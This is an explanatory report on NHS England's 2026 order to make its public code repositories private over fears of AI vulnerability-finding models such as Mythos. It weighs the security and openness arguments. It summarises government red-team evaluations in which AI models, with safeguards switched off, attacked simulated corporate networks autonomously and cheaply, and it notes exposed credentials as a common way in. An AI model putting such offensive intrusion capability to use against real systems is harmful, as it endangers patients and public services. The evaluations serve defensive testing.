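# NHS England's withdrawal of its public source code over AI security fears

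## What NHS England ordered in April 2026

NHS England is the public body that runs the health service in England. For years it published much of the code its own programmers wrote, for anyone to read and reuse. On 29 April 2026, in an internal guidance note called SDLC-8, it told staff to make its code private by 11 May unless a board approved an exception. It said it was worried about new AI models, which had become very good at reading code, and gave as its example Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had announced three weeks before.

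Former officials and free-software campaigners objected at once. On 14 May the Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit that sets digital standards for the UK government, published guidance telling public bodies to keep code open by default. Johannes Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found no sign that NHS England had reversed its decision by 23 November. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that wants publicly funded software to be open to the public. People still disagree about whether hiding the code made the health service safer and what its drawbacks were.

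The order came from NHS England alone, though much of the coverage referred simply to "the NHS". SDLC-8 did not apply to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, which run their own health services.

### Code, repositories and licences

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write and then build into working software. Anyone who has it can work out how the software behaves and look for mistakes. Having the code does not by itself give anyone access to the running system or the records it holds. Marcus Baw, a freelance developer and clinical informatician, said in Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) that the code can be public while the data stays private.

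A repository holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. A password saved there by mistake and deleted the next day remains readable in the history. (Programmers call passwords, keys and access tokens "secrets", and the standard advice is never to put them in a repository.) NHS England keeps its public repositories on GitHub, a website that hosts code for developers worldwide. The owner of a repository can change its settings to make it public, so that anyone can read and download it, or private, so that only accounts the owner has approved can open it.

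Copyright still applies to code that the public can read, so people need a licence to use it. Code is open source when its licence lets anyone read, reuse and change it. NHS England mostly chose the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

On 26 June 2025 NHS England had about 950 public repositories, according to its *Open Source Healthcare Statistics*. They sat in seven GitHub "organisations", which are shared accounts. NHS Digital was the largest with 445, followed by NHS Connect with 200, NHS England with 157 and NHSX with 103. The remaining 47 belonged to NHS.UK, NHS 111 Online and a small account for disease registration. The NHS Digital and NHSX accounts are named after formerly separate bodies that NHS England has since absorbed. GitHub users had made about 1,700 forks of this code, which are copies under their own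 accounts that they can alter. The same statistics list NHS Wales as a separate organisation, with 42 repositories.

The contents vary widely. The NHS.UK frontend, a well-known project, is a kit of ready-made buttons, forms and page layouts for building NHS websites. NHSX published the source code of the NHS COVID-19 app during the pandemic. Näder's list of code that has since disappeared from public view includes material for vaccination and screening services and the analytical code behind some health statistics. SDLC-8 covered all of these alike, which matters because an attacker might learn something from the workings of a live vaccination service but next to nothing from a page layout.

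### The rule before the order

In early 2026, three sets of rules made code open by default, meaning that a team publishes its code unless it has a specific reason not to.

The NHS also had its own service standard, which lists what a team building a digital service for the NHS should be able to show it has done. The current version of its twelfth point, *Make new source code open*, dates from December 2019. Teams must make all new source code open and reusable under a suitable licence. They should write it in a public repository from the start, leaving out secrets, and keep ownership of it so that the service doesn't depend on a single supplier. The reason given is that the public paid for the code, so other people should be able to build on it. There are few exceptions, and the only example given is code that would reveal a sensitive policy before the government has announced it. Under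 the NHS summary of the standard, a team that wants to keep specific parts closed needs "a convincing explanation".

Point 12 of the government-wide Service Standard has the same title, *Make new source code open*, and almost the same wording. It also allows "specific subsets" of code to be closed, with an explanation.

The Technology Code of Practice also obliges departments to "be open and use open source". In *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament on 25 March, the minister Ian Murray (2026) called the Code the primary set of criteria for controlling government spending on technology. Until the end of March 2026, departments generally needed central approval to spend more than £100,000 on a public-facing digital service, or more than £1 million on other technology, and assessors compared each plan with the Code and the Service Standard. From 1 April, each department became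 responsible for applying the standards itself, with central checks only above a limit set by the Treasury. This removed much of the central checking four weeks before SDLC-8, but it probably made little difference here, because spending approval is a check on new projects and would not have stopped anyone from making an existing repository private.

*Making source code open and reusable*, the government's guidance for teams, tells them to publish configuration code (the files that determine how a system is set up). It warns that a list of exact software versions makes it easier for an attacker to spot the outdated ones, and it tells teams to have a plan for patching whether the code is open or closed. Even code that enforces security can be public. Cryptographic algorithms, for instance, improve when outsiders examine them, provided the keys stay private. The guidance assumes that the reader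 is a human, or at most a fairly simple scanning tool. Much of the later argument is about whether its advice still holds when the reader is far more capable.

### The missing policy pages

NHS England's commitment to open source already looked weaker. On 22 December 2025 Digital Health News reported that it had removed the open-source policy pages from its websites without an announcement. Baw had noticed that the old addresses led to error messages, and that NHS England had not replaced the pages or consulted on removing them.

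An NHS England spokesperson called the removal of the policy pages a routine clean-up, saying the policies had lapsed in 2021, when NHSX merged into other bodies. The spokesperson added that NHS England still followed the government's service standards, which set out its position on open source. But a source working with NHS England told Digital Health News that the organisation removed the policies because of security concerns and because it did not believe it had the capacity to maintain open-source software.

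Both explanations could be true, since a clean-up is a convenient time to drop a policy that nobody wants to defend. The second rests on one anonymous source. If that source was right, some people at NHS England were uneasy about public code more than three months before anyone outside a small circle had heard of Mythos, and the new model gave them a reason to act. The official explanation also has to fit the fact that NHS England was still telling the press in December 2025 that open by default was its policy.

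### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos) on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described it as a general-purpose model that could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker can use. In a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years and allowed anyone who could connect to a machine to crash it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering. The AI Security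 Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, also evaluated Mythos that month.

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, put that six to twelve months away and added about 150 organisations in fields such as healthcare that the first group had hardly covered. When NHS England issued its order, few people could use Mythos, and they had it for defence, so the danger was that attackers would soon get a similar model.

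### SDLC-8

The plan leaked before the order took effect. Neowin's *Is this the end?* reports that someone described only as a senior technical person at NHS England said the organisation was "changing our tack" on writing code in the open, and would remove most of its repositories "until we're on top of that risk", meaning the risk from Mythos and similar models. The remark reached Terence Eden, who has worked for GDS and was head of open technology at NHSX, where he helped write the policies that NHS England was about to abandon. An anonymous remark relayed by a committed opponent is weak evidence on its own, but Eden said several people inside the NHS had leaked him the same story, and the text of the order soon confirmed it.

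On 29 April, NHS England sent staff guidance called SDLC-8, which it did not announce to the public. SDLC usually stands for "software development life cycle". Digital Health News, whose reporters saw the document, published the fullest account of it in *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*. The guidance's central rule is that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May 2026. A repository may be public only where there is "an explicit and exceptional need" and the Engineering Board, an internal NHS England body, has formally approved it.

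Teams could make their repositories private straight away. Teams that wanted an exemption had to declare it by email by the end of 6 May. They had one week, including a bank holiday, to learn of the rule, review what they had published and make a case for keeping some of it open.

In the note, as quoted by Digital Health News, NHS England wrote that public repositories raise the risk of revealing code, architectural decisions, configuration details and other context, especially now that AI models such as Mythos can take in large amounts of code and reason about it. It called the new rule a "red line" that would hold while it assessed what the changes meant, and said any publication would be a deliberate and reviewed decision. In the quoted passages, it did not point to any particular flaw in its software or to a report of one.

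SDLC-8 therefore reversed the default in the old standards, which had required a team to give a convincing explanation for keeping a specific part of its code closed. Teams now needed approval to keep any code open, and the need had to be exceptional. The order also covered everything NHS England had already published, including inactive projects, whereas the old standards were about new code.

The order also left the old rule in place, at least on paper. *Reverse NHS England's decision to make its code repositories closed-source*, Beedell's petition on Parliament's website, treats the NHS service standard as the previous policy and asks for its return. But Näder was still citing the standard in November as NHS England's own current rule. The order forbids NHS England teams to publish new code that the standard requires them to publish.

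New Scientist broke the story, and an open letter asking NHS England to keep its code public appeared on 1 May. The letter had 74 signatures when Digital Health News reported on the order. Two weeks later it had more than 2,000, according to *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Eden, 2026). The FSFE also objected, on 4 May, in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), which identified the note as SDLC-8 and described its exception rule.

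An NHS England spokesperson told Digital Health News that the organisation was "temporarily restricting access to some NHS England source code" to strengthen security while it assessed the effect of rapid developments in AI. The spokesperson said it would keep publishing code "where there is a clear need".

The statement is milder than the order. It refers to "some" source code and a "clear" need, whereas SDLC-8 referred to "all" repositories and an "exceptional" need. "Some" may prove more accurate if the Engineering Board granted many exemptions or teams were slow to comply. "Temporarily" matches the note, which keeps repositories closed by default for as long as the assessment takes. But NHS England gave no end date for the assessment, in the statement or in the quoted parts of the note, and did not say what finding would lead it to open the code again.

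### What prompted the order

Two accounts give a more specific cause than general unease about AI. On 17 May, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026) that NHS England had closed its repositories in response to vulnerabilities reported to it under Project Glasswing. In September, *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article for the Open Source Security Foundation, gave the same explanation in nearly the same words. Both state this as fact without giving a source.

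Willison's post is a short notice that links to Eden's article of the same title. Eden wrote that he did not know what discussions had taken place inside NHS England, but that "it looks to me like" a small group there had received a report of potential vulnerabilities found by Mythos and had overreacted. This was an informed guess, but the later accounts left out that it was a guess. The OpenSSF article also dates SDLC-8 to early May, although NHS England issued it on 29 April. This small error is another reason not to count the article as independent confirmation.

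An earlier and better source is HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears*, which the health service trade journal published on 6 May, the last day for requesting an exemption. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), HSJ "understands" that NHS England issued the guidance after a group of researchers with access to Mythos told it that the model could detect and expose vulnerabilities in open-source software used across the NHS. One of the researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, spoke under his own name. He runs the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works on protecting open-source technology. The lab used advance access to Mythos to find flaws in open-source NHS software, and Harbuz alerted NHS England. He said the flaws were not unique to the NHS, and that an attacker who used them could seriously affect services the public relies on. He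 also thought closing the code would not improve security.

The warning itself is fairly well supported, because a named person says he gave it and a specialist journal reported it within days. The evidence that it led to the order is weaker. Journalists use wording like "HSJ understands" for something they have been told and believe but cannot attribute to anyone. NHS England did not mention a warning in its statement to Digital Health News. The leaked remark does not settle the matter either, because it could have come from someone who had just received a list of flaws or from someone who had only read the news about Mythos.

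The name Glasswing seems to be an inference as well. The Patient Safety Learning summary describes the lab as having "advance access" to Mythos but does not mention the programme. The inference is reasonable, because Glasswing was the obvious route to such access in April 2026 and Anthropic did not name most of the 40-odd additional organisations in its announcement. It does not imply that NHS England itself was a member, and HSJ reported that the warning came from outside the organisation.

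It is also unclear whose code had the flaws. HSJ's article opens by describing "pretty severe" vulnerabilities in "commonly used software", while the summary refers to both "open source software used across the NHS" and "open source NHS software". Most modern programs use components that other people wrote and published. If the flaws were in such components, NHS England could not hide them by closing its own repositories, because the components would stay public elsewhere. Closing the repositories would at least make the flawed code harder to obtain if NHS England had written it itself. Harbuz's comment that the flaws were not unique to the NHS fits shared components somewhat better, though it could also mean that other organisations make similar mistakes.

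Researchers using Mythos probably warned NHS England about flaws, and it is plausible that the warning prompted or hastened the order. NHS England has not publicly confirmed this, and the anonymous explanation from December, if accurate, suggests that the idea of closing the code predated the warning. Eden has requested the internal deliberations under the Freedom of Information Act and was still waiting for a reply in mid-May.

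## The case for making the code private

NHS England has not published a full argument for its order. The public has the passages of SDLC-8 that journalists quoted, a two-sentence statement from a spokesperson and a leaked remark from a senior technical person. *NHS goes to war against open source* (Eden, 2026) gives the longer version of that remark, which describes Mythos as "more sophisticated at finding vulnerabilities". NHS England did not tell The Register, a technology news site, which AI threats to its repositories it considered most serious (Jones, 2026, *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns*).

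Anyone who wants to weigh the decision therefore has to supply part of the reasoning. A fair version goes like this:

1. New AI models can take in large amounts of code and reason about it. NHS England wrote this in SDLC-8. It did not mention cost, but the argument also needs the reading to be cheap, since otherwise few attackers would bother.
2. Public repositories reveal the design of systems, their configuration and other context, as well as flaws. NHS England wrote most of this too, though the quoted passages do not mention flaws.
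3. An attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to close all of them. NHS England did not say this in public, but it is a standard argument in security.
4. The NHS has old systems and few engineers, so it fixes things slowly. This is also a reconstruction.
5. Closing the code for a while costs little, so it makes sense to close it first and study the risk afterwards. NHS England did say that the restriction was temporary and that it was assessing the risk. It did not say that the cost was small.

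### What a repository gives away

Repositories that are harmless on their own can give an attacker useful context when read together. Suppose one names an internal service, a configuration file in another shows what software the service runs on, and notes in a third explain how staff get an account. An attacker who read all three would know what to target. Few people would read hundreds of repositories to look for such a combination, but an AI model can. NHS England probably meant this by "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning". This risk would also explain why it did not simply ask each team to check its own code, because each team would see only its own part.

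NHS sources told Jones that very few of the repositories contained anything remotely sensitive. The article's examples are documentation, architecture diagrams and internal tools, such as web apps for managing clinic times. Architecture diagrams may not be harmless, though, if the worry is that a model will work out how the systems connect. "Very few" also implies that some repositories were sensitive, and with only twelve days between the order and the deadline, closing everything was much faster than finding those few among hundreds.

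Passwords accidentally left in public code are perhaps a more likely risk. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four big AI developers broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of the break-ins relied on simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. Martin does not say where the credentials had been exposed, but the change history of a public repository is a well-known place to look for them, and a model can search a great many histories.

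### What the AI Security Institute found

The best public evidence on what the models can do comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos in April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which required it to exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

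These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines many. AISI therefore also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to finish a second range, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

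The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. AISI had left a route for the model to find, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Even this limited finding was worrying for NHS England, because a hospital with outdated computers and a small IT team may have more in common with AISI's test network than with a well-defended company.

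By December AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in, as AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

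AISI tested three OpenAI models on its hardened cyber range. Each started on a machine with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research department. The models were given that objective "and nothing else" (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

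The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, the small chunks of text in which models read and write, which is as much text as seven million lines of code at a rough ten tokens per line. An agent rereads the same material many times, so $168 is not the price of reading seven million new lines. Still, these costs suggest that a criminal group could afford to have a model read everything NHS England had published.

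Several of the test conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear.
- The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
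- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or a human guide might have improved them. The test did not show whether the models could have avoided detection or done lasting damage on a live network.

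The safeguards matter less than they might seem to, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's restrictions. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones, and it has since found smaller gaps. It cautioned that these findings did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos made.

The December results support NHS England's expectation that the models would keep improving quickly, though it could not have known those results in April. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

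### Did the models have the source code?

AISI does not report giving the models their targets' source code in either test. In April, AISI gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. In the Zero Energy test, the models started with only their objective and had no internet connection, so they could not have downloaded any code. Much of what they attacked was Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public.

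The tests are good evidence that AI models are dangerous attackers, but they do not show that public code makes the models more dangerous, which is a problem for NHS England's case. If anything, they show how much a model can do without public code.

Other evidence fits the argument better. Mythos, for instance, found flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, which are both open source. The security company Irregular has also tested models on real software and hardware instead of simulated networks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the "Elite" category. Even these results do not separate the effect of having the code from the skill of the model.

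NHS England could reply that hiding the code of little-known software may matter more than the AISI tests suggest. AI models are trained on decades of writing about how Windows works and where its flaws are, but hardly anyone has written about the internals of a vaccination booking service that exists only in England. For software like that, the repository may be the only detailed description an attacker can get. This argument is plausible, but the AISI tests cannot confirm it because they did not compare attacks with and without the code.

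### Attackers, defenders and slow repairs

In discussing the April evaluation, *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, slightly oversimplifies when it repeats the usual claim that defenders must patch everything while attackers need only one success. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and a defender who blocks one of them may stop it. Mythos completed more than two-thirds of the steps in The Last Ones on average and still failed in seven attempts out of ten. But a model can try repeatedly at little cost, and the two Astra models found a complete chain every time they finished a run.

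In principle, defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. But Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. An attacker loses little if a model's idea doesn't work, while a hospital, for example, has to be sure that a live system will still work after a model changes it.

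When a team fixes a flaw in a public repository, attackers can study the change to work out what the flaw was. The risk is greater for software that many hospitals install separately, because those that are slow to update remain exposed after the fix is public. NHS England can largely avoid this problem on a website it runs itself by installing the fix before publishing it.

The NCSC's 2026 warnings support the idea that old weaknesses are the main problem. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the danger came from flaws "tolerated for far too long" that attackers could now find and exploit at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He also said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. An organisation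 that depends on such software has to keep up with those patches while it looks for flaws in its own code.

At the time, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This makes the threat to a service that is slow to fix weaknesses more concrete, but attacks on known weaknesses do not tie that threat to public code.

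### Why a health service has more to lose

Most organisations can shut down a system for a few days to repair it, but a hospital that loses its records or test results still has to treat arriving patients, with less information. It also can't always replace its computers when it wants to, because expensive medical equipment may work only with old software.

The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 showed how a cyberattack can disrupt NHS care. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that scrambles a computer's files so that attackers can demand money to restore them, and it spread by itself between Windows computers. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that it disrupted about a third of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It also infected almost 600 GP practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the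 total at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further to reach an emergency department.

Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, two months before WannaCry, and the NHS's own technology body had told trusts to install it, but many had not. In mid-April a group of hackers published a ready-made way to exploit the flaw, and four weeks later attackers used it in a worldwide attack, without the help of modern AI. A health service that needs months to install a fix therefore has good reason to fear AI models that work in hours.

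WannaCry is much weaker evidence about source code. It exploited Windows, which is closed-source, and hit computers run by individual trusts and practices. Making every NHS England repository private would not have stopped it. The attack shows how a slow repair can harm patients, but NHS England still needs a separate reason to think that its public code makes such an attack more likely.

### Who supported the decision

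Digital Health News reported that cyber security experts supported caution and open-source advocates objected, but the only supportive expert it quoted was Saif Abed, a founding partner of The AbedGraham Group, which advises on cyber security. Abed called the order "a sensible temporary step" given how quickly AI was changing the threat.

Abed supported closing the code but said NHS England should next publish an assessment of the threat that systems like Mythos pose to the NHS, and should have a funded strategy for reducing the risks. Abed said this would serve both patient safety and national security. On this view, closing the code is a first step that would be hard to defend if the rest never followed.

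Analysts at the research firm Forrester also warned that open-source software would face a genuine threat once powerful models reached the public, and Jones added that Anthropic's $4 million donation was unlikely to do much about it. Their warning covered all open-source software, including software that NHS England uses but does not own and so cannot make private. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) called for urgent investment in resilience after years of "tech on the cheap". Harbuz, who had warned NHS England about the flaws, thought the danger was real but opposed closing the code. Many more experts agreed with NHS England about the threat than publicly endorsed its response.

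### Closing first and reviewing later

The best argument for acting before the assessment was finished is that wrongly closing a repository is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one open. NHS England can reopen a harmless repository next month, but if an attacker has already copied a dangerous one, making it private won't take the copy back. When an organisation doesn't yet know which repositories are dangerous, it can be reasonable to accept many small, reversible mistakes to avoid an irreversible one.

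The timing also made some sense, because attackers were not yet expected to have a model like Mythos. A health service that is slow to fix security flaws could reasonably want to keep its code private and check it in the months before they were.

This reasoning works best for code that NHS England had not yet published, because nobody outside the organisation has a copy. Code that had been on GitHub for years might already have been copied, which is what NHS England feared. SDLC-8 treated old and new code alike, but a good argument for keeping new code private does not automatically justify withdrawing code that was already public.

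To justify making its code private, NHS England first has to show that publishing it makes an attack noticeably easier, cheaper or more likely than if the attacker could only probe the running service from outside. Showing that AI models are good at hacking, or that a repository contains something an attacker would like to read, is not enough. A government scan of public code and a study by the consultancy ControlPlane are both relevant to this question.

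The case also holds only if making a repository private takes that advantage away. GitHub users had already forked the code many times, and nobody knows how many other people had downloaded it. If an attacker can easily find a copy, withdrawal mainly inconveniences honest users.

Finally, NHS England has to use the time it gains to fix the code. Making a repository private doesn't remove its flaws, and models will keep getting better at finding them from outside. Repairs need money and staff, which is why Abed asked for a funded strategy as well as an assessment.

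## The case for keeping the code public

Many of the people who objected to the order knew the subject well but weren't neutral, because they had spent years persuading public bodies to publish code. Eden, for example, had briefed ministers on open source while he worked in government.

The critics make three technical claims. They say AI models can attack a running website or a finished program without seeing its source code. They also say that making the originals private does not hide the code, because copies already exist, and that public code becomes safer over time, because outsiders find and report flaws. Their other arguments, about what the code contains, who paid for it and who should be able to check it, do not depend on these claims.

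### Is most of the code harmless?

Eden wrote that most NHS repositories hold things like data sets, guidance, research tools, internal tools and web page designs, and that nothing in them could realistically lead to a security incident. NHS staff who spoke anonymously to The Register said much the same. Eden also told New Scientist that Mythos was certain to find a bug if it scanned a repository, but that the bug would "almost certainly not" cause a security problem in a live NHS service. The blogger Dan quotes this passage at length in *NHS England rushes to hide software over AI hacking fears*.

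The distinction between a bug and a security problem is fair. If a script that draws charts for a report mislabels an axis, that is a bug. But the script runs on an analyst's computer, where attackers can't reach it, and the mistake would be of no use to them anyway.

*The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026), an outside look at withdrawn code, gives Eden some support. List browsed an archive of repositories that UK public bodies had removed from GitHub and found a lot of website code, some data analysis for government reports and odd pieces of server code, which List called "flotsam and jetsam". However, the archive covers much more than the NHS, and List was not checking it for vulnerabilities.

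Eden sorts repositories by purpose, but a programmer can leave a password in any of them, including those that don't seem risky. In *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, Kobie (2026) reports that the consultancy ControlPlane used Claude models to examine 349 codebases from 33 public-sector organisations and found security problems in two-thirds of them. In one case, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, had left a Microsoft login credential on GitHub for 18 months. The credential still worked when ControlPlane tried it, and it opened all of the organisation's SharePoint sites, where staff keep shared documents.

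Harbuz also opposed closing the code, but he was more worried than Eden about what it contained. This may be because Eden was talking about typical bugs, while Harbuz was talking about the particular flaws he had reported.

Eden's "almost certainly not" is also about one bug, whereas NHS England had about 950 repositories. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an incident, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one incident would be about 61%. The one in 1,000 figure is made up, but the calculation shows that Eden could be right about nearly every repository while NHS England still had a problem.

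The argument that the code is harmless therefore gives good support for sorting the repositories and closing only the risky ones, but much weaker support for leaving them all public without checking. Sorting takes work because someone has to search each repository's history for secrets, but ControlPlane's study suggests that AI models can now do much of it.

The argument is also awkward for the critics, because if most of the code is dull, the public loses less when it disappears. List thought people probably needn't worry about the code already removed, and was more concerned about what public bodies might delete next.

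### The Covid app

Eden's main precedent is the NHS's pandemic contact-tracing app. NHSX published the app's code, documentation and a description of its architecture as soon as the app became publicly available. Millions of people installed it. Eden says that hostile powers examined it closely and that the published code caused no security incidents.

Eden worked on the release, so he knows the case well but also has a stake in it. He now says the team was very confident that publishing was safe. An older post on his blog lists open-sourcing the app among his many worries in April 2020, although he may have been worried about the deadline.

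The app is good evidence that a sensitive national service can sometimes publish its code safely, but much weaker evidence of how often publishing leads to trouble. If publishing led to trouble one time in five, a single release would still go well 80% of the time, so one success is little help in distinguishing a 20% risk from no risk. Being 95% confident that the risk is below 1% would require about 300 similar cases without an incident.

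"No incidents" can only mean that nobody traced an incident to the code, and attackers rarely explain how they prepared. The app also received far more attention than most NHS software, so it is a poor guide to the inactive projects covered by SDLC-8, which perhaps nobody had looked at for years.

A bigger problem with the precedent is that NHSX published the app's code years before Mythos existed. NHS England argues that models like Mythos have changed the risk, and the app's earlier success can't show that this is wrong.

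NHS England's own record would be better evidence than one app, because it covers hundreds of public repositories over several years. NHS England has not publicly cited any incident that began with one of those repositories, though most of that record also predates Mythos.

### What the public paid for

The open letter is based on the principle that "code paid for with public money should be open to the public" (tvararu, *Open letter urges NHS England to uphold open source commitments*). The signatories say that this principle is in both the government's design principles and the NHS service standard, and that NHS England is now retreating from it. The FSFE makes the same demand across Europe under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!"

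Paying for something does not always give the public a right to see it. Taxpayers also fund police investigations, and few would want the files published while a case is open. The critics mostly accept this. A version of the letter's principle includes the words "by default", and the FSFE objected to a "blanket" policy. NHS England also allowed exceptions to its rule. Both sides accept that some code should be public and some private, but they disagree about whether publishing code or withholding it needs to be justified. The default matters because teams with a week to review hundreds of repositories will apply it to most of the code.

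The critics also argue that publishing code saves money. NHSX explains on an NHS analysts' page that other government developers can reuse open code, which avoids duplicated work and reduces costs across government. People outside government reuse it too. One developer commented under Eden's article that an NHS module for hosting websites had been "quite helpful" and had given them a good look at how someone runs that kind of site at scale.

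At least one other department went on publishing code after NHS England's order. In *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, Stevens (2026) describes how the housing ministry opened the code of a system that had managed data for Homes for Ukraine, a refugee housing scheme, for about a year. The team weighed the same considerations as NHS England before choosing to publish. Stevens, the system's lead developer, admitted that it can be daunting to have your mistakes on show and accepted that some code may have to stay private for security reasons. She thought other public bodies would save time and money by reusing the work, though her post doesn't put a figure on the savings.

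Critics also argue that open source makes public bodies less dependent on their suppliers. Baw told Digital Health News in December 2025 that more open source would cut the NHS's technology costs and make it less reliant on American companies. But he was talking largely about the software the NHS uses, and NHS England can keep using open-source software after making its own code private. The FSFE's argument applies more directly to NHS England's own code, because a new supplier can take over public code without asking the old one for it. NHS England could get much of that benefit from private code too, as long as it owns the code and can hand it over.

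### Code that people may need to check

NHSX (2019) went beyond promising reuse and said the public had a right to see the code it created and understand the algorithms it used, and should be able to examine the code for flaws. The reason is that software now makes or shapes decisions that officials used to explain on paper. If a program decides which patients to invite for screening, for example, its code is the most exact account of who gets invited.

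The same is true of official statistics. Someone counting the people on a waiting list has to decide whether a patient waiting for two operations counts once or twice, and what to do with records that lack a date. A written summary of the method may omit these choices, but the code includes them all. Näder's list of withdrawn code includes some used to produce such statistics, so those figures are now harder to check.

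Official bodies had been pushing analysts towards more openness. NHS-R Community's *Open code in the NHS* lists several of their publications, including Ben Goldacre's review of how to use health data for research and government guidance from March 2023 on open-sourcing analytical code.

The critics' case is probably strongest for this kind of code. An analyst usually runs it inside the organisation, on data that outsiders can't reach, so publishing it shows the method but gives attackers little to exploit. That assumes the analyst has kept passwords and patients' details out of the repository, which someone would need to check.

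Code that handles patients' records in a live service is a harder case, because people have more reason to want to know what it does with their data and attackers have more reason to study it. Critics tend to argue that publishing NHS code in general is harmless and keeps the NHS accountable, but these two arguments often apply to different repositories. The first works best for code that few people need to inspect, such as page layouts, and the second for code that might help attackers.

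Baw's example of the dangers of closed code is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 people who ran local post offices. Baw said that even in court it was impossible to work out what had gone wrong in every case. If the code had been open, he argued, someone would have found the faults much sooner, and some people would not have died or gone to jail.

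Horizon shows how much damage an institution can do when it trusts a computer over the people it accuses and they have no way to check the computer. Publishing the code might not have prevented this, because somebody with the right skills would still have had to read it, find the faults and persuade the Post Office to listen. But the accused and their lawyers could have given the code to an expert, and that alone might have changed some of the trials.

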